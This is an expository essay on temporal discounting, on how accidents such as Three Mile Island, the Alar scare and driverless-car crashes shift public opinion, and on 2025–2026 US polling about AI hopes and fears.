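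People rarely know the yearly chance that a promise will fail. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that this uncertainty can turn exponential discounting into hyperbolic discounting. Suppose, for example, that half of all promises have a 1% chance of failing each year, the other half have a 30% chance, and nobody can tell which is which.

In the first year, 15.5% of the promises fail, and most of those are flimsy. By the end of the fourteenth year nearly all the flimsy promises have failed, so only 1.2% of the remaining promises fail in the fifteenth. The failure rate for the whole group therefore falls, even though each kind of promise has a constant failure rate. Someone who can't tell the kinds apart should therefore discount the first year heavily and the fifteenth year lightly.

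Sozou's result is the same argument with every possible failure rate included. Call the failure rate λ (lambda). The chance that a promise survives for t years is e^(−λt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Sozou supposed that a person thinks low values of λ are more likely than high ones, and that the likelihood of each value follows the curve (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). The average value of λ under this curve is k. To find the overall chance of survival, multiply the chance of surviving at each rate by the likelihood of that rate, and add up the results:

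∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

The integral from zero to infinity is exactly the hyperbolic weight. Other beliefs about λ would give somewhat different curves, but the discount rate would still fall over time as long as the person was unsure of λ.

In the worked example, a k of 0.25 reduced the cure's value from 30 to 6.3. On Sozou's account, a patient person could arrive at the same value by thinking the cure has a 21% chance of arriving. Many experts doubt the timetables for AI's medical benefits, so 21% is not an unreasonable guess.

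Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's theory can't explain every change of mind. A promise that has lasted several years is more likely to be reliable, so a person who reasons in Sozou's way should become more willing to wait. But a taxpayer who postpones her return in April has become less willing to wait.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch either some raspberries that should ripen soon or some better blackberries that should ripen later, and either might ripen early. At first it watches the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and they stay green, that becomes less likely. The raspberries also become less likely to ripen early, but this matters less because they were due soon anyway, so the bird eventually switches to them.

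Both theories could apply to promises about AI, but they make different predictions. A research programme that keeps meeting its targets should gain supporters over time, as in Sozou's theory. But if many supporters were hoping for an early breakthrough and none came, support could fall even though the official date had not changed.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested whether doubt explains discounting. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between a smaller sum now and 1,000 yen after delays ranging from a week to 25 years. The students then estimated their chance of receiving the delayed money. Their estimates fell hyperbolically as the delay grew, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose confidence fell faster also tended to discount more.

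Doubt didn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. Students who marked down the delayed money more for a given amount of doubt didn't clearly discount more steeply for delay, and the researchers concluded that impatience plays a separate part. With 31 students, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The students also gave their estimates after making their choices, so some may have reported low confidence to justify taking the sooner money.

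The studies of money don't show whether doubt or impatience is more common among people who are unimpressed by promises about AI.

### From a person's own money to everyone's future

Most of this research asked people about their own money, often over a year or less, so it may not apply well to public benefits that may take decades.

A person can prefer $250 now to a slightly larger sum next year without being impatient, because they can invest the money and earn interest. They can't invest a cure. In the third study by Hardisty and Weber, 20% of participants mentioned interest or investment when explaining their choices about money, and none did so for air quality. Yet participants discounted the two about equally, which suggests that interest did not drive most of them. High discount rates inferred from people's purchases may be harder to interpret, since Carson and Roth Tran (2009) note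 that tight budgets, missing information and the trouble of making a transaction complicate such decisions.

Hardisty and Weber designed their environmental questions to resemble questions about money. The changes in air quality lasted only a few weeks in two of the studies, and they asked participants in the first study to consider only their own preferences. The researchers say the results probably don't reflect how people discount real environmental outcomes.

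Public benefits also tend to build up over many years, and people often like things to improve. Frederick and colleagues cite research in which most people preferred a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical one with falling wages, although the falling wages paid more money sooner. A technology that brings slightly larger benefits each year could therefore be more popular than any of the three formulas would predict.

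How much a delay shrinks a benefit depends heavily on when people already expect to get it. In a 1988 study by Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. By analogy, someone who already counts on AI curing Alzheimer's might see a slowdown in AI research as a serious loss, while someone who doesn't might place little value on speeding up the cure.

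Giving a date instead of a number of years can change how long a wait feels, and it also makes people discount less steeply. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, asked students in London to choose between pairs of sums such as £370 in September 2003 and £450 in June 2004. Students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time when the question gave dates, 27% when it gave the delay in months and 19% when it gave the delay in weeks. The gap was just as wide in another experiment in which two participants received real money, with 65% choosing to wait when shown dates and 22% when shown delays. Discounting was hyperbolic only when the researchers described time as a delay.

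Wording alone can double or triple the share of people who choose to wait, so the discount rate k can't be a fixed personal trait that researchers measure with money and then apply to medicine.

A benefit that is decades away may also go mostly to other people. A 75-year-old may give no weight to a cure due in fifteen years because she expects to be dead by then, while her neighbour of the same age may give it full weight because she is thinking of her children. Their answers need not reflect how patient they are. Measuring discount rates also cannot settle the moral question of whether it is right to give less weight to people in the future.

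## How does one accident turn opinion against a technology?

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear power stations outnumbered those who didn't by 26 percentage points, but shortly afterwards the gap was one point. Very few Americans lived near the plant, so nearly everything they knew about the accident came from the news or other people.

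Journalists can report an accident much more easily than a death that a technology prevented. An accident has a date, a place and often victims with names and photographs. When a safer machine saves a life, usually nobody can tell whose. Harms that come a few at a time are also hard to report. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) notes that road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, yet people react more emotionally to plane and train accidents.

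Negative wording also attracts slightly more readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In each test, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

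Those percentages are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about 32 clicks for every 100,000 views. A reader wouldn't notice the difference, but it could matter to an editor who chooses headlines all day. Sad words increased clicks, while words associated with fear reduced them. Because the competing headlines belonged to the same story, the tests can't show whether people would rather read about a plane crash than a new vaccine.

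Readers may respond to frightening stories differently when choosing what to share than when choosing what to click. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing, which other people can see, whereas clicking is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) also reports that people share negative news more. News of an accident could therefore reach many people who never chose to read about it.

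### Small accidents with large consequences

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each person or device that relays a signal can strengthen or weaken it. Their account runs roughly like this:

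- Something goes wrong, or somebody reports that it might.
- Scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends pass on some of the information and leave out the rest.
- People interpret what reaches them using mental shortcuts, their values and the opinions of those around them.
- They act on it by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new rules.
- Their actions have costs of their own, sometimes for companies that had nothing to do with the event, and these costs become news too.

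In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, theirs included, fell by more than 25%.

Information about a risk can be filtered before it reaches journalists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. Reporters therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, and little about exposure through the air.

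According to Kasperson and colleagues, a large amount of coverage can make a danger seem greater even when the coverage is balanced, and so can drama or open disagreement between experts. During the Three Mile Island accident, journalists reported that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off. The bubble did not explode, but people living nearby had to decide what to do before they knew that it wouldn't.

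The framework's most useful idea is that people read an accident as a signal of what else may happen. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear plant may alarm them far more if it suggests that the operators don't understand or control the technology. Early polls after Three Mile Island fit this idea. Between 50% and 75% of respondents, depending on the question, rejected the view that the accident was a freak occurrence. In the Washington area, 52% thought a "much worse" accident was at least somewhat likely.

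Treating an accident as evidence of how risky a technology is can be good reasoning. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that engineers are right to expect one serious accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor. She gives a 10% chance to a pessimist who expects one every 500 years. Then an accident happens within the first 500 reactor-years. The chance of that was about 5% if the engineers were right and 63% if the pessimist was. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, she should raise the pessimist's chance of being right from 10% to 59%, even if nobody was hurt. This invented example shows why a count of casualties can understate what people learned from an accident.

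Society can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. All three worried the public less than they worried experts. A framework that can explain both too much concern and too little is difficult to prove wrong. Kasperson and colleagues didn't call it a finished theory, and they hoped later research would show which events get amplified and why.

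Some experiments have found amplification on a small scale. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in which people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as it travelled. But people outside a laboratory can check a message against other things they know, much as the Basel students did when they remembered foreign floods but didn't expect them in Switzerland. Research published by the British safety regulator HSE (2001) found that the public drew on personal experience and several sources. It concluded that the framework raised useful questions without fully explaining the media's influence.

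### The Alar apple scare

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, proposed a more specific mechanism called an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition. People join in because they learn from what others appear to believe, and because they sometimes say things they don't fully believe to stay on good terms with others. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades that will help their cause.

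One example is Alar, a chemical that American growers applied to apples so they would stay on the tree longer and grow redder. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Alar, drawing on a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The group estimated that among 22 million pre-school children, between 4,700 and 6,000 would eventually get cancer from Alar and UDMH, a substance it breaks down into. According to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, schools took apples off their menus and parents hurried to supermarkets to demand produce without pesticides.

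Imagine a father who missed the programme but hears that his daughter's school, and then a neighbouring one, has stopped serving apples. He concludes that the danger must be serious. But both head teachers were reacting to the same broadcast, so their decisions were not new evidence about the chemical. One of them may not even have been worried, and may have removed the apples only so that angry parents wouldn't accuse her of poisoning their children. When the father throws out his own apples, his neighbours have one more reason to think that apples are dangerous.

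Officials then tried to reassure the public. The EPA's acting chief, John Moore, called the NRDC report "gravely misleading" and said it relied on data that scientific reviewers had rejected. The argument kept Alar in the news. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, withdrew it from use on American food crops that June.

Concern about Alar was much older than the *60 Minutes* broadcast, although the episode looks like a textbook cascade. NRDC's *All About Alar*, an account by a party to the dispute, says that studies had raised doubts since the early 1970s and that the EPA had proposed bans in the mid-1980s and again in January 1989, a month before the programme. The baby food company Gerber stopped accepting treated apples in 1986, and Maine and Massachusetts had also banned Alar by 1989. The programme can't have prompted those decisions. For years many journalists used Alar as shorthand for a false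 alarm, but Negin's *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* argued that they were wrong.

Alar's defenders also had a case. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary*, also from an advocacy group, objects that the mice developed tumours at several times the maximum dose they could tolerate. It adds that the National Cancer Institute judged Alar a weak carcinogen in 1978. A substance can cause tumours at a very high dose and still do little harm in the amounts found on an apple.

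Going by the NRDC's own figures, someone could reasonably want Alar banned and still let a child finish an apple. The figures work out at about 250 cancers per million children, or one child in 4,000. Since roughly four in ten Americans get cancer anyway, a child's lifetime risk would have gone from about 40% to 40.025%. Few parents would have changed their shopping if they had seen the risk put that way. But American regulators often start to worry about a pesticide when it causes one cancer per million people, and this was 250 times as many.

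The claim that the Alar scare was a false alarm also spread by repetition. Negin counted 160 references to Alar in 80 articles from 1995, and nearly all presented the scare as unfounded, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. Each writer presumably relied on earlier ones, just as the father relied on the schools. A cascade can explain why a belief spread so widely and quickly, but whether the belief was correct depends on the toxicology.

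The scare did little lasting damage to the apple industry. One newspaper put the growers' losses at $100 million, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that crops and sales had recently reached record levels. Some small farmers may have gone out of business in the meantime.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

*Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review in *Resources* of more than forty polls, describes how support for nuclear power changed in the months after the accident. The table shows the lead of supporters over opponents of building more nuclear plants in surveys by the pollster Harris.

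| Time of survey | Supporters' lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support recovered as the accident left the headlines, fell when a presidential commission published its report, and then recovered again, roughly as the availability heuristic predicts. But after nine months, supporters had regained only about half of their lost lead over opponents.

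People's opinions about safety hardly changed. A week after the accident, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", two points more than the previous October. The share who thought them very or somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. Perhaps some people had already thought such an accident possible and were reassured that nobody died. Others took it as proof that only luck had prevented a catastrophe, and the two reactions may have cancelled out. In another poll, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference (HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*).

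American opinion had started to turn against nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% favoured one, a reversal of earlier results. A survey soon after the accident found virtually the same level of opposition. Someone who saw only the later survey would probably have blamed the accident for this opposition.

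Pollsters disagree about how the 1986 Chernobyl explosion affected American opinion of nuclear power. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argued from a long series of polls that Three Mile Island had left the public ambivalent and that Chernobyl then produced lasting opposition. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% favoured it. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a firm that specialises in polling on nuclear energy, describes only a slight drop in support in 1986, which had reversed by the autumn.

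People give different answers about building new nuclear plants and using existing ones. In 1994, 57% of Americans told Gallup they favoured using nuclear energy. Wording can matter even more. Among 12 questions that pollsters asked after Three Mile Island, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety the question contained.

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is a better test of whether accidents shape American opinion for long, because Gallup asked the same question before and after it. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* (2025) puts support at 62% in 2010, the highest it had measured. Supporters still outnumbered opponents in every survey up to 2015. A majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, five years after Fukushima, and Gallup links that opposition to low petrol prices. The public split evenly in 2019, at 49% each,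 and by 2025 support was back at 61%.

In 2026, 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45% favoured one, compared with 63% and 34% in 2001 (Gallup (2026)). Any lasting effect of the accidents on American opinion has weakened over those 25 years.

Germany reacted very differently to Fukushima. Germans had protested against nuclear sites since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of the country (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). Around 2000 a coalition that included the Greens agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After Fukushima about 250,000 people joined protests, and within weeks the government had taken eight reactors offline. By May it had gone back to the 2022 deadline. In a 2015 survey 81%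 of Germans supported the phase-out. The last reactors closed in April 2023, slightly late because of an energy crisis.

Fukushima led Germany to restore a decade-old plan to phase out nuclear power. Without the anti-nuclear movement and that earlier agreement, the same pictures from Japan might have had a much smaller effect in Germany, as they did in the United States. Three Mile Island had also affected countries unevenly. *The accident heard around the world*, published in Resources, reports that 97% of the French had heard of it and only 13% thought France was immune from a similar accident, but France went on building reactors.

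### Had costs already stopped American reactors?

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the timing doesn't strongly support the common view that the accident caused the decades without orders that followed. Orders fell from a peak of 41 in 1973 to two by 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40% came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, 2013).

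Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* gives several other reasons for the slump. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year in the early 1970s to about 3% by the end of the decade. Utilities normally want 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but from 1975 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates were heading for 20%, which is ruinous for a company that must borrow for ten years before selling any power. Reactors were also becoming expensive in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had suffered a comparable accident.

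This is a strong objection to the simple story, but it doesn't rule out some effect from the accident. Koomey accepts that new safety rules after 1979 raised the cost of half-built plants. Public concern may have been raising costs even before then. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns had helped to lengthen average construction time from seven years in 1970 to twelve.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reach the opposite conclusion to Koomey's. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if it had kept growing. They start from an official hope of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so 1,000 plants were very unlikely, and the estimate of deaths is probably far too high.

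Accidents appear to play a larger role in evidence from many countries than in the American figures. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) reports that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed worldwide after 1986, mainly because democracies took longer to build them. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels. Qian interprets this as a sign of political capture by energy companies, which would mean that an existing lobby took advantage of the accident. Because of the slowdown, countries also kept older, less safe reactors running for longer.

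### Deaths from going without nuclear power

When a country closes its nuclear plants, it usually burns more of other fuels. To find out what replaced Germany's reactors, Jarvis and colleagues used power station data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much each station would have generated, hour by hour, with and without the closures. Coal and imports made up most of the difference. The researchers estimated that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner, in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, reports the number of deaths behind that figure and values the extra pollution at $8.7 billion.

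Dividing one by the other gives about $8 million per death, so the headline cost depends heavily on the value the researchers put on a life, and also on their model of what each plant would have done. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still conclude that the phase-out would seem worthwhile only to policymakers who significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

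If a major accident would cost €200 billion, the closures would be worth their cost only if the reactors would otherwise have had such an accident every 25 to 67 years, which few engineers would expect. A German who thinks a nuclear disaster would be much worse than its monetary cost could still prefer the pollution, but she would be accepting several hundred or more deaths a year to avoid an accident that would probably never happen.

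Doctors can't tell whether a particular heart attack happened because a reactor closed, so nobody can identify the people who died. The estimates of deaths come from comparing pollution levels with death rates. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that this lack of salience may help explain why the phase-out stayed popular.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear reactors shut down and imported fossil fuels replaced them, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died during very cold spells. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, more than they attributed to the accident itself, including the evacuation. The government might therefore have prevented many of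 these deaths by subsidising heating, whether or not it restarted the reactors.

### Driving instead of flying after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed everyone aboard four hijacked planes and thousands of people on the ground. Many Americans avoided flying in the months afterwards. Driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it, so the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer wondered whether some of them had died in road accidents because they chose to drive.

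In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died, more than the number of passengers and crew on the hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the count to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths. Traffic on interstate highways also increased during that year, which is consistent with people driving long distances instead of flying.

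This method attributes every death above the average to fear of flying, but roads might have been busier or more dangerous that year for other reasons, such as the weather. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for weather, road conditions and existing trends. They estimated an even larger effect, 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all.

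Su and colleagues disagreed in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), finding no convincing national increase in driving or road deaths beyond the usual trends. Road deaths had risen in the Northeast, as had citations there for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They thought stress may have made people near the attacks drive badly. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) that driving increased most near New York and in states with good highways and plenty of cars, and that road deaths rose more where driving increased more.

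Some travellers may also have given up flying to avoid the new queues at airports, not because they were afraid. Extra road deaths probably did occur, since three of these analyses suggest it, but the number could be anywhere from a few hundred to a couple of thousand, and fear accounts for only some of them. The effect was temporary, and American air traffic was back at about its old level within three years.

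### Driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests after the crash.

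On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, the company had not shown officials the full video. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

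The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Since 2021 it has reported unsure respondents separately, so the earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber death | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
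| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise injury | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose by ten points after Herzberg's death, but it had been even higher a year before she died. The largest increase in the later surveys, from 55% to 68%, came months before the Cruise accident, and the survey after that accident showed no increase. AAA suggested that crashes caused by drivers who relied too much on existing driver-assistance systems might explain the earlier rise. If so, accidents in cars with human drivers made people more afraid of driverless ones.

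Meanwhile, the evidence on safety was improving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared crashes during 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that seriously injured someone and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. These differences would still be large if the estimates for human drivers were somewhat too high. It isn't yet clear how often the cars kill people, because American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so less than one death would be expected over the distance studied.

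In the 2025 survey, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before. The still-low figure suggests that a good safety record reaches the public slowly, if at all, because people don't hear about the crashes Waymo avoids.

Direct experience may influence opinion more. Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing driverless cars, and found that people who had shared the road with one expected greater safety benefits from them. This result is a little more convincing than surveys of driverless taxi passengers, who mostly trusted the cars before choosing to ride in them, because pedestrians and cyclists have less choice about meeting one. However, the survey was done before Herzberg's death, and people who were interested in the cars may have been more likely to notice them.

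Accidents and experience don't fully explain how much people trust driverless cars. Accidents seem to affect trust for some months, and experience probably raises it, but something else moved opinion by more than ten points in a year with no obvious driverless-car disaster.

### Opinions recover more easily than reactors

In most of these cases, people moved away from a danger that was sudden and heavily reported towards one that does its damage a little at a time. Germans breathed more coal smoke, some American travellers drove long distances, and people who refuse a driverless taxi usually get into a car with a human driver. (Apples are an exception, because growers could manage without Alar.) Such a change can kill more people than it saves without producing an event that would turn opinion back.

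Public opinion has mostly recovered, sometimes within months, but decisions made while it was low have lasted much longer. Uniroyal didn't bring Alar back to American orchards when apple sales picked up, and General Motors has not restarted Cruise's taxi service. Germany can't easily reopen a reactor that engineers have begun to dismantle, whatever Germans now think of nuclear power. A few weeks of alarm can therefore matter for decades if a government or company has to make an expensive, irreversible choice during that time.

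These cases are also famous because the public reacted so strongly. In 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, there was a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Koomey lists it among the events that damaged the industry's credibility, but few people outside the industry remember it. To find out how often one accident turns opinion against a technology, researchers would also have to count the accidents that the public ignored, and most of those have had no books written about them.

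## What do people hope and fear from AI?

No AI accident is as famous as Three Mile Island, but Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In that survey, 52% said the spread of AI into everyday life made them feel more concerned than excited, compared with 37% five years earlier. The share who felt more excited than concerned had halved, from 18% to 9%.

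Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52%. It has barely moved since. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the most likely cause is its popularity and the publicity around it. But among adults under 30, the share has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a different trend in another yearly survey. The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had already been 40% in 2023. The last two years alone would suggest that opinion was souring fast.

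The choice of answers matters even more than the choice of years. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while only 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, reported no such middle answer; 34% expected more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 55% expected more harm. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found that, of 1,000 people, 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 37% disagreed. Because the questions differ in subject as well as format, no single figure should be quoted as the share of Americans who think AI is worth having.

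### Present experience and forecasts

Few pollsters ask separately about what AI is doing now and what it will do later, but some of their questions are clearly more about one than the other. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how chatbots affect them today and what AI will do over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March about the next 10 years. In April, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life, as Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. The table leaves out people who gave a neutral answer or none.

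| Subject | Period | Good effect | Bad effect | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and one's own productivity | Now | 30% | 5% | Pew Research Center |
| Chatbots and one's own creativity | Now | 21% | 11% | Pew Research Center |
| One's own life | Now | 26% | 30% | Balara |
| Privacy | Now | 13% | 63% | Balara |
| The United States | Next 10 years | 17% | 42% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
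| Oneself | Next 20 years | 23% | 31% | Pew Research Center |
| Society | Next 20 years | 16% | 40% | Pew Research Center |
| Number of jobs | Next 20 years | 5% | 71% | Pew Research Center |

The most favourable answers concern what people have experienced themselves, while the least favourable is a forecast about jobs. About half of Americans use chatbots and 30% say chatbots help their productivity, which is roughly three in five users. People who found chatbots useless may have stopped using them, which would raise that share.

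This result counts against the idea that people judge AI by its present harms. Fear about privacy fits the idea if voters were thinking of how AI already affects privacy. But the most widespread fear, job loss, is largely a prediction, and it outweighs a benefit that many of the same people already enjoy.

A predicted harm can still be vivid. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator* (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). Tversky and Kahneman thought that a compelling story like this makes an event seem likely. In this one Theusch could lose his own job, and he may also be right about the trucks.

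Temporal discounting doesn't easily explain the forecasts. A person who expects AI to be bad for society over 20 years expects the benefit to be too small, or expects bigger harms alongside it, rather than giving too little weight to a distant benefit. Pew asked what would happen, so a perfectly patient person could give the same answer. The length of the period doesn't seem to matter much, since the results for 10 and 20 years are nearly identical, though they come from different people and slightly different questions.

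People are more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on themselves, including at work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Annenberg's figure for workers was higher, at 41%, perhaps because the question covered lost hours as well as lost jobs (Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026)). When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% called it that risky for the average American.

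One explanation is that people know their own lives from experience but learn about society from the news, which reports more harms. But people's answers about jobs can be consistent with each other even if the news has no influence. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate one job in ten should predict fewer jobs and also expect to keep her own. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 63% expect fewer jobs, although most of them do not work.

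### Experts expect more from AI

Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compared the views of 5,410 adults with those of 1,013 American experts, whom Pew found mainly through AI conferences. It reported that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The experts were also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% against 64%).

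Both groups were considering the same 20 years, so impatience probably doesn't explain the gap. They disagreed about how much good AI will do. The experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to spend their careers on it. Many earn more if it succeeds, so their hopes aren't a neutral standard for judging the public's views. The interviews took place in the second half of 2024, and AI has changed so much since then that experts may now answer differently.

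### Curing disease is the most popular hope

The largest survey of Americans' hopes for AI was commissioned by Anthropic, a company that sells AI (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Nearly half (48%) put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes. Helping people with disabilities came second, with 36%. Job loss worried 64% of respondents, while 56% worried about people becoming so dependent on AI that they can't think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation.

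Fear of unemployment scored 64 and hope for a cure 48, but this doesn't show that the fear is stronger. Anthropic warns against comparing the numbers, because it measured hopes and fears differently. People had to pick three hopes from a list of 17. They could report as many of the 20 fears as they liked, rating each on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted anyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher.

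Someone who would love AI to achieve all 17 things on the first list and is slightly uneasy about all 20 on the second counts as having three hopes and 20 fears. If everyone had picked their hopes at random, about 18% would have chosen each one, so the 48% who chose cures is a very high share for a single item. The 52% who left out cures may want them too, but want three other things more. The 64% includes both people who are very worried about unemployment and people who are only somewhat worried about it.

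Anthropic has an interest in the answers. Its chief executive has publicly predicted that AI will help cure the kinds of disease that topped the list of hopes, and the company chose which hopes and fears to list. A sample of 52,000 makes the random error tiny but doesn't reduce any bias from the wording of the questions. Still, the company also published unflattering results, including that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest score for any institution in the survey.

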